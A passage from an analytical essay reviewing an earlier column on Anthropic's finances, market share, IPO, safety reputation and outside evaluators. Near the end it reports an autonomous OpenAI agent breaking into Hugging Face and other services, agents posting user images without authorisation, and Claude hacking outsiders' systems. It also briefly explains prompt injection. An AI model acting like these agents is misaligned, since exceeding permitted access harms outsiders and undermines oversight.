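The White House has become more willing to talk to Amodei, though it still disagrees with him. It did not invite him to its dinner in September 2025 but hosted him at a lunch with Huang and others a year later. Sacks, who still advises the administration, rejected the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, but it is also investigating OpenAI. As of December 2026, the Pentagon is still the only part of the government that treats Anthropic itself as a threat. A court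 ruling supports the Pentagon's position, though the full D.C. Circuit could overturn it.

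## Anthropic's sales to businesses

Anthropic's sales grew in 2026 despite the blacklisting and the export order, but the column was written much earlier, when there was less evidence about the business. It reported that Anthropic's run rate had risen from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to over $4 billion in July 2025, and that 80% of its revenue came from businesses. Investors had last valued the company at $61.5 billion, and there was talk of a new funding round at $100 billion. OpenAI was much larger, with a run rate of $10 billion and a valuation of about $300 billion.

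Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation dated from March 2025, when its run rate was $1.4 billion, so its investors had paid about $44 for each dollar of run rate. By July sales had tripled and the outdated valuation came to only about $15 per dollar, which made Anthropic look cheap beside OpenAI at about $30. The $100 billion valuation under discussion also proved too low. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September at a valuation of $183 billion.

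Readers can check the column's figures against the audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in the October 2026 prospectus. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### How Anthropic charges its customers

Sacra reports that usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Anthropic charges for usage by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. If a company's chatbot reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 to answer a question, the company pays less than two cents.

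Programming uses far more tokens. An AI agent working on a large program reads many files, changes some, runs tests, reads the results and tries again. If it reads two million tokens and writes 100,000, the job costs $10 at list price, though Anthropic discounts text the model has already read. One programmer can start several such jobs a day, so a fairly small number of programmers can bring in a lot of revenue.

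At first Anthropic sold this ability largely through other companies. Cursor, for example, a code editor with AI built in, sent its users' requests to Claude through the API and paid Anthropic for each one. In February 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, a few months before OpenAI had anything similar. Claude Code had a run rate of more than $500 million by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Anthropic's funding announcements. The later figure was about 18% of the company's total run rate. Users pay for Claude Code by the token or through subscriptions, which cost individuals $20 to $200 a month.

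With Claude Code, Anthropic also began competing with its own customers, including Cursor, which has since built its own model, Composer 2.5, on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic keeps more of the revenue from finished products, but each new one gives another group of API customers a reason to leave.

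The column's figure of 80% of revenue from businesses is hard to check exactly, because companies buy subscriptions as well as API access. However, customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 provided 74% of revenue, and very few individuals spend that much on a chatbot. Small companies could easily bring the share to 80%, which PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) still gave in June. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts it at about 85%.

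### Checking the run rates

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is only about half of the run rate of $9 billion that Anthropic reported for the end of that year, and growth alone explains the gap. If a run rate rises at a steady percentage through the year, revenue for the year equals the rise divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor:

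revenue = (final run rate − initial run rate) / ln(final run rate / initial run rate)

InterCapital gives run rates of about $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. The formula gives an estimated revenue of $374 million for 2024, close to the audited $386 million. For 2025, when the run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion, it gives $3.6 billion. The audited figure is almost $1 billion higher because the run rate grew fastest early in the year, more than quadrupling by July and then doubling by December. Quartz's claim that Anthropic took in $10 billion in 2025 was more than double the audited figure, probably because someone mistook a run rate for revenue.

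Amodei had hoped for another tenfold rise. From a run rate of $1 billion, that would have meant $10 billion by the end of 2025, and Anthropic narrowly missed it at about $9 billion. But the accounts show that revenue for the whole of 2025 was almost twelve times that of 2024. The results differ because the run rate compares one December with the next, while annual revenue compares whole years, so growth early in 2025 counts for more.

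The quarterly figures allow a closer test. The table below takes revenue and computing costs from Rijo, Sacra and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and run rates from Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* and later reports. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average run rate over those three months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Reported run rate | Computing cost per $1 of revenue |
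|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | $1.5bn | $1.4bn (March) | $2.50 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $3.1bn | $3bn (May) | $1.80 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $5.5bn | nearly $4.5bn (July) | $1.50 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | $8.2bn | $7bn (October) | $1.40 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $18.9bn | about $14bn (February) | $0.70 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $46.2bn | $47bn (May) | $0.50 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $67.8bn | $65bn (July) | $0.60 |

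The reported run rates are close to the accounts in every quarter. Where the differences are larger, the run rate dates from early in the quarter and is lower than the accounts. Amodei therefore gave The Economist honest figures. This was far from certain at the time, because a company can inflate a run rate by basing it on an unusually good month.

InterCapital quotes Amodei as telling CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026, but revenue that quarter was only 2.3 times that of the quarter before. He must have meant an annual rate, since a business that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year.

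### Losses and the cost of computing

The column warned that Anthropic was burning through cash, and the accounts for 2025 support this. According to Reuters' reading of a draft of the prospectus, summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which its running costs exceed its revenue, grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. Computing alone cost $7.33 billion in 2025, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue.

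In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 per dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.60, though people often describe Anthropic as the more economical of the two big AI start-ups. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue for the year at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified.

Many headlines used a much larger number, Anthropic's net loss of $41.97 billion. About $34 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for a note that will become a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's valuation triples before the note converts, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company must record a $2 billion loss although it has paid out no cash.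 The charge reflects a real cost to existing shareholders, because the company could later have sold those shares for more, but it has nothing to do with whether Anthropic can sell Claude for more than it costs to run.

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June 2026. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue had grown faster than computing costs. Those costs include developing new models as well as answering customers, so Anthropic must have been earning considerably more from a typical request than it spent on serving it.

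Anthropic did worse in the next quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million between July and September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The loss was mostly due to the $5 billion Anthropic spent renting computing power at short notice, which costs much more than renting it years ahead. The loss also includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, and without that charge Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

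Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its S-1 and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is partly because so much of the money had arrived that year, but it does mean the cash burn the column worried about was small compared with what investors proved willing to provide.

Anthropic's spending commitments are now the greater risk. By the beginning of November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, with some running until 2045. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year, which would not quite cover those payments and would leave nothing for staff. Anthropic could draw on its savings for a year or two, but its plans only make sense if sales keep growing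 quickly.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to spend on computing. According to Sacra, customers have contracted for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic has yet to record, which is less than three months' sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, considers this mismatch a threat to the company's profit margins if demand slows. Dina reports that Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's xAI are easier to leave. But under its contract with Google, Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing whether it uses it or not.

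Anthropic has a reason to risk ordering computing power years ahead: data centres take years to build, and it has just seen how expensive computing power is at the last minute. If it had ordered only what its 2025 sales justified, it could not have served its customers in 2026. But it could end up with too much, because it is now ordering for 2030 based on the fastest growth it may ever have.

### Dependence on large customers

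In 2025 two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters did not name them, so they may not include Cursor. If both had left, Anthropic would have lost about $1.1 billion of the year's sales and would still have had to pay for most of the computers that served them.

This dependence has eased. The five largest customers together made up a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. By the third quarter their combined share had fallen to 21%. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), to more than 11,900 a year later. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each.

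Anthropic's smaller customers, some 40 million of them, paid about $230 each on average, roughly the price of a year's basic subscription. Together they provided 26% of revenue, or about $9 billion, over the year to September 2026. Anthropic's consumer business is therefore about twice as large as the whole company was in 2025, even if some of these customers are in fact small firms.

Existing customers are also spending much more. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even though some had left. For most software companies, 120% would be a good result. If the ratio applied to all customers, those already buying in the third quarter of 2025 would account for about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion that Anthropic took in a year later. So far, the freedom to leave has worked in Anthropic's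 favour, because customers can also spend more without negotiating a new contract.

Anthropic also depends on the companies that resell Claude. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. All three have invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and all three compete with it. Anthropic has also committed to pay them a total of at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Big companies find it convenient to add Claude to their existing Amazon bill, but Amazon could make a competing model just as convenient to buy.

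Nolan also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, an unusual disclosure for a company that sells itself on caution. That is about $2 billion of its $33.2 billion in sales over nine months. Enforcing the rules properly would therefore cost Anthropic a substantial sum, though not enough to endanger the company.

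### Who sold the most through the API

The column repeated a claim, based on Anthropic's own data, that Anthropic led the market for AI sold through APIs. The claim was plausible. If usage charges made up about 79% of Anthropic's revenue in July 2025, as they did in 2026, they were bringing in a little over $3 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion, so Anthropic would have been ahead if OpenAI got less than about a third of its revenue from its API. That is quite possible, since OpenAI makes most of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions.

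Five days after the column appeared in print, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey that supported the claim. Menlo had asked 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and larger companies which models they used. Anthropic had 32% of companies' usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so the survey is hardly independent. The sample is also so small that, even if it were perfectly random, chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points between two equally popular suppliers.

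Menlo's next survey, in December 2025, was more convincing. It covered 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies, and Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A gap of 13 points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. But a larger sample doesn't correct for bias, and Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, may find it easier to reach people who already like Claude.

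The payments company Ramp got a very different result for April 2025, when about 32% of the American businesses it serves paid OpenAI and only 8% paid Anthropic. Ramp issues company credit cards and pays bills for tens of thousands of these businesses, so it can see whom they pay. It has no obvious reason to favour either company, and a payment is better evidence than an answer to a survey.

Ramp counts customers, while Menlo tries to measure how much they use or spend. A design studio with one $20 ChatGPT subscription counts for as much in Ramp's index as a software company that pays Anthropic $10 million. Ramp also misses customers who buy Claude through Amazon or Google, because their payments are recorded as cloud computing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through such marketplaces. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible. In mid-2025 many more businesses bought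 from OpenAI, but those that bought from Anthropic probably spent more through the API.

By April 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on Ramp's measure as well, with about 34% of businesses to OpenAI's 32%. This supports Anthropic's position more strongly than either of Menlo's surveys, but it came nine months too late to justify the column's claim. The lead isn't secure. Sacra notes that in one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Tokens are a poor measure of revenue, since a cheap model can process many more of them for the same money, but the ranking shows that many developers were choosing on price.

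### The backlash over prices

By the summer of 2026 companies had begun to complain about their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that on 1 June, within hours of Anthropic's first confidential filing for a share sale, Sam Altman told CNBC that concern over costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that, for many that had invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* singled out Claude Code, which quickly gets expensive if nobody monitors token use, and noted that some organisations had already cut back.

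Charging by use made this almost inevitable. A company knows what 100 software subscriptions will cost, but if it gives 100 programmers a coding agent, the bill depends on how many jobs they start and how many times the agent has to try again. An agent that fails five times before it succeeds costs more than one that gets the job right immediately, although the customer gets the same code.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without those cuts and discounts, growth would still have been only about 52%, assuming customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices.

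Customers who limited their use because of the cost may have had a larger effect, which the $600 million wouldn't include. Mowshowitz offers other explanations, writing that many users disliked several of Anthropic's new models, that OpenAI had released an impressive competitor, and that companies may use less AI in the summer. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these causes. Growth was also bound to slow at some point, since two more quarters of 144% growth would have taken revenue to nearly $70 billion a quarter, about 15 times Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025.

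The backlash had not reduced Anthropic's sales by the end of September. Growth of 47% every three months would still more than quadruple a company's revenue in a year. The complaints matter more for future sales, because Anthropic has committed to paying for a huge amount of computing while customers are looking for cheaper models and Chinese companies are giving theirs away.

### From $61.5 billion to the stock market

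The complaints did not trouble investors much. After the September 2025 round, Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at $965 billion. The May round put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had been worth about five times as much as Anthropic.

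Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81.3 billion, so Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, or a little over 5% of the company. It was the largest initial share sale on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, although SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion when its banks used their option to sell more shares.

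The price was above the range Anthropic had proposed, but the valuation fell short of the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had described as the expected range in October. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17. That raised the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, then recovered to about 45% above that price by 4 December, according to Fortune.

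The rise in Anthropic's valuation from $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion in 20 months may turn out to be a mania, but sales rose even faster. Investors paid about $44 for each dollar of run rate in March 2025, $27 in February 2026 and $21 that May. If the run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October, as Sacra estimates, buyers at the November offer price paid about $19. That is less than half the March 2025 figure, though the company can't plausibly grow another fiftyfold.

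## Whether a safety mission helps to sell AI

Anthropic's customers could have bought from OpenAI or Google. The Economist explains their choice of Claude with the column's boldest claim, that safety is central to Anthropic's mission and "it turns out it sells well, too".

The argument that safety helps sales starts with Anthropic's choice of market. Its founders thought entertainment and leisure products might be addictive, so they concentrated on work, where most people spend most of their time anyway. Amodei calls this focus "synergistic" with the mission. Companies want AI they can trust, and they respect Anthropic's research into why models go wrong. Anthropic also kept increasing the computing power behind its models, so companies that chose Claude for safety didn't have to accept a worse product.

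The columnist concedes a good deal with the point about computing power. A very careful company with a second-rate model would have few customers, so they must mean that safety adds to the appeal of a model that is already good.

The story about addictive products is less convincing. Amodei told Fortune that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". ChatGPT was already a huge success when Anthropic released Claude, so a small newcomer had good reason to leave consumers to OpenAI, whatever it thought about addiction. Ethical worries may better explain why Anthropic has stayed focused on businesses since. Amodei argues that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. An employer that buys AI gains nothing when its staff use it compulsively. But charging by the token also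 creates a bad incentive, because Anthropic earns more when an agent fails and has to try again.

The rival explanation is that Claude writes good code and companies would buy it whatever its maker believed. According to Fortune's profile, which has "AI safety" in its headline, Claude wins business customers largely because it does better than its competitors at tasks those customers care about. That was especially true of programming, where Claude led almost every public benchmark until late 2025. Claude Code, which accounted for much of Anthropic's growth, also had little to do with any ethical plan. Anthropic built it for its own programmers and sold it only as an afterthought.

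The two explanations lead to different predictions. If only quality matters, companies will use whichever model is best for each job, leave when a competitor catches up, and ignore changes in Anthropic's policies that don't affect the product. If the mission matters too, some customers will stay with Claude even when it is behind or overpriced, and the companies with the most to lose from a mistake will be the most eager to buy it.

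### What buyers say and do

Menlo Ventures, the Anthropic investor behind the market-share surveys, polled 600 IT decision-makers at American companies in autumn 2024 for its report *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they had moved to a new language model, 46% cited "security and safety considerations", 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

Safety came first, which fits the column's argument, but the result is weak evidence. With 600 respondents, chance alone can move each figure by about four percentage points, so the four reasons are practically tied. Performance and capabilities both concern quality, and might well have come first if Menlo had combined them. The wording is a bigger problem, because "security and safety" covers both managers who worry about leaked passwords and those who worry about human extinction, and the first group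 is surely larger.

In Menlo's smaller survey of July 2025, only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Companies may have stayed out of loyalty to a mission, or because switching meant rewriting instructions and testing everything again. OpenAI's customers were also staying. Developers seem less loyal where switching is easy, judging by how well a cheap OpenAI model did on OpenRouter.

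Customers' own accounts are more informative. The one that best supports the column comes from Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams. Nick Johnston, who runs its technology partnerships, told Fortune that Salesforce's customers had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. The pressure came especially from finance and health care, where a leak or an error is very expensive, which fits the prediction about companies with most to lose. Fortune adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' impression. However, Johnston was describing other people's reasons, and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has clashed with Amodei over Amodei's warnings about jobs, so the company evidently doesn't need to share Amodei's opinions to buy his product.

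The other customers in the article mostly talk about quality. The design company Figma built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, then chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". It still uses OpenAI and Google for other features. IBM liked Claude's ability to handle old programming languages such as COBOL, which banks still use. The drug company Novo Nordisk tried many models and built a system around Claude that compiles a clinical trial report in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its office software, but switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations after finding that it handled them better. Because Microsoft had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI, its choice is strong evidence for the simpler explanation,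 that customers choose Claude for its quality.

Price limits this appeal. Rob Thomas of IBM said that IBM's new programming tool needed Claude, but that "if we'd only built on Claude we'd probably miss the mark on price". In December 2025 most companies would still pay more for slightly better accuracy on essential tasks. Kahn, who wrote the profile, warned that this could change as the gap between models narrowed, and the complaints about AI bills in 2026 suggest he was right.

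None of the customers in the article mentions Anthropic's research into how models work, which the columnist thought they respected. Lightspeed, Mhatre's venture capital firm, argues that customers will eventually need it, because a company can't answer a regulator's question about an AI decision with "the model said so". This is plausible for a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. But it is a forecast, and Lightspeed has invested in both Anthropic and Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for this kind of research.

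### Reliable products and catastrophic risks

Much of the confusion comes from the word "safety", which can mean reliability, such as not inventing a refund policy, or preventing misuse, such as refusing to help a terrorist make a virus. Anthropic's salespeople mostly mean reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told Fortune that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely make things up. She said this "shouldn't really be a massive enterprise differentiator" but was one for now.

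The same research can make AI safer and help to sell it. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. It also uses separate models, called classifiers, to check what users type and what Claude replies. A classifier that stops users from extracting instructions for a bioweapon works much like one that stops them from extracting a company's secrets. Another worry is prompt injection, in which an AI assistant obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in, say, an email it is reading. A company that has studied for years how models slip out of control should be better at preventing this. This overlap is the best argument for the column's claim, and it would hold even if no customer cared about Anthropic's mission.

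The overlap is only partial, though. Years of work on catastrophic risk had not made Claude competent at running a shop. In a 2025 test, it managed the vending machines in Anthropic's office, where it told staff to send payments to an account that didn't exist and gave them all a 25% discount.

The harm from a man-made pandemic would fall on everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay extra to prevent one. A drug company may even be annoyed by the safeguards if they block ordinary questions from its biologists. Amodei seems to agree. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he listed Claude's strong biological safeguards among measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Anthropic can therefore lose sales through safety measures that protect everybody else, even though measures that protect the customer help it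 sell.

Anthropic does advertise its larger worries. During the 2026 World Cup it ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, according to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. A football broadcast is not an obvious way to reach IT managers, so the commercial probably did more for Anthropic's reputation with the public. The public had already shown some interest in its principles when people switched from ChatGPT to Claude during the dispute with the Pentagon.

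### The race to the top and outside evaluators

Amodei also wants a safety-minded company to sell a lot because of his idea of a "race to the top", in which one company sets an example for others to follow. He told his critic that this is far more effective when the company setting the example is at the frontier. Nvidia objected to the phrase in a statement to Fortune (2025), saying that lobbying for regulation is "not a 'race to the top'". That is a fair complaint about lobbying, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's example changes what other companies do.

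The best recent test is the use of outside evaluators. They normally examine a model from outside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and talk to the people who make decisions about it. In an essay in September 2026, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators. By 12 September Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years.

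Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

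A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, on tighter terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

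NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is right about the lack of standards, which Anthropic had also pointed out in September.

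Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's main competitor followed its example within two weeks, at least in words. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. One of its agents had just caused a serious security breach, and both companies had signed a White House accord on advanced AI that committed them to working with outside evaluators. In November OpenAI presented its programme as a way to keep that commitment and didn't mention Altman's promise. Outside evaluators were also gaining access to AI companies' models before Amodei's essay. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

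OpenAI would therefore probably have let some evaluators in anyway, but Anthropic's example seems to have led it to do so sooner and given critics a higher standard by which to judge it. This is a modest race to the top, in which OpenAI is some way behind Anthropic.

Anthropic's openness also has limits. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader category than those it had described three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for someone who fears a race, but any company with trade secrets could give it. METR was free to share its main conclusions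 about risk and to disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers cannot check that evidence themselves.

### Changes to Anthropic's own promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the standard example of the race to the top. First published in September 2023, it set out which safeguards a more capable model would need and promised that Anthropic would hold back if it couldn't provide them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. Their timing fits Amodei's theory, but the British government had also asked AI companies to publish safety policies before its summit that November, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to Anthropic.

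Anthropic has since weakened the policy. Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was replying to, listed nine complaints about the company's conduct over the previous year. One was that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Another was that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules for models it uses only internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

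There is a case for his view, because if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and the world might be no safer. But a race to the top requires one company to accept a disadvantage before the others do. If Anthropic will slow down only when its competitors do, their pace limits its caution, and they influence Anthropic when it is supposed to influence them. The argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to have influence would also excuse almost anything that keeps the company ahead. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei admitted the company could have handled better.

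Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise without making Claude any worse as a product, so the change is a rough test of whether customers pay for the mission. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Many buyers probably never noticed the change, but those who were paying for the mission ought to have been watching for it.

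Amodei answered Calvin with his own list of costly choices, including the delayed release of Mythos, the refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at a substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list makes it hard to believe that safety is only marketing. But critics who share Amodei's fears can accept the list and still think that Anthropic makes the danger worse by competing so well.

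Those critics have some evidence from the company itself. Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told Fortune that Anthropic would make specialised versions of Claude only if they helped with a hard problem in general intelligence or created "a flywheel effect" that speeds up progress towards superhuman AI. Claude Code qualified because AI that writes code can help build its successors. By October 2026, according to Calvin's list, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei says this is ordinary business that began before he called for a slowdown. NPR reports that METR's findings on the subject made others in the field worry about how close the leading companies are to AI that improves itself without human help.

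OpenAI and Google would surely have built coding agents without Anthropic, perhaps a few months later. So Anthropic's effect on the overall pace of AI development is uncertain, as is its effect on safety practices. But competitors have a stronger reason to copy a product that brings in billions of dollars than to copy a safety policy. Dubach makes a similar point about Anthropic's founding ideas in *Two Anthropics*. He thinks the belief that a careful company must stay at the frontier is "doing fine", while the race to the top is "colliding with the company Anthropic became".

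### Ravi Mhatre's prediction

At the end of the column, Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed, one of Anthropic's large investors, predicts that Anthropic's focus on safety will benefit the company when models one day "go off the rails". He adds: "We just haven't had the 'oh shit' moment yet."

An event should count if a model does something that neither its maker nor its user intended, this causes real harm to outsiders, and the incident becomes widely known. The prediction comes true if customers then move to Anthropic faster than they already were. The flaw in Fable that led to the export order of June 2026 doesn't qualify, because it involved people getting round the model's safeguards. It also hurt Anthropic, which lost a main product for almost three weeks.

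A much better candidate came that summer, when an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. Moon (2026) reported on 29 July, in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*, that the agent had breached other services too. OpenAI published an official report in August. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed its transparency while asking for people the public could trust. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, unauthorised message boards were central to the breach. More cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two from late August. In one, OpenAI's agents posted 53 user images online without the company's knowledge.

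If any event of 2026 fit Mhatre's prediction, it was this one. But the prediction works best if the disaster happens to another company, and Claude had also hacked into outsiders' systems, so Anthropic was in no position to present itself as the safe alternative. Anthropic wrote to Congress that those incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had bad goals, and later retreated from the letter. In October TechCrunch reported that Anthropic couldn't reliably control its agents and was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

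Anthropic's sales don't show customers flocking to it for safety. Its revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face attack became news. Growth might have been even slower without the attack. Big companies also take months to change suppliers, so some benefit could yet appear. But most of OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave, because the agent had attacked someone else's computers. A law firm that used GPT to review contracts could carry on as before. An agent that wiped a bank's records while working for the bank would be a much better test of Mhatre's idea.

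Anthropic gained more in influence. Clark titled his account of the AI employees' July letter "After the warning shots come the pleas", and by September the heads of competing labs were supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown. Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Lightspeed may profit from the alarm even if Anthropic's customers never respond to it. It backs Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that is now working inside OpenAI. The Information says OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

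## Investment from Gulf states

By the summer of 2025, Amodei did not think venture capital firms such as Lightspeed, or even Amazon and Google, would provide all the money Anthropic needed. The column treats his decision to seek more in the Gulf as the clearest case of conflict between Anthropic's principles and its need for cash. But Anthropic had already gained a shareholder backed by Gulf money more than a year earlier.

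### Saudi Arabia and the FTX shares

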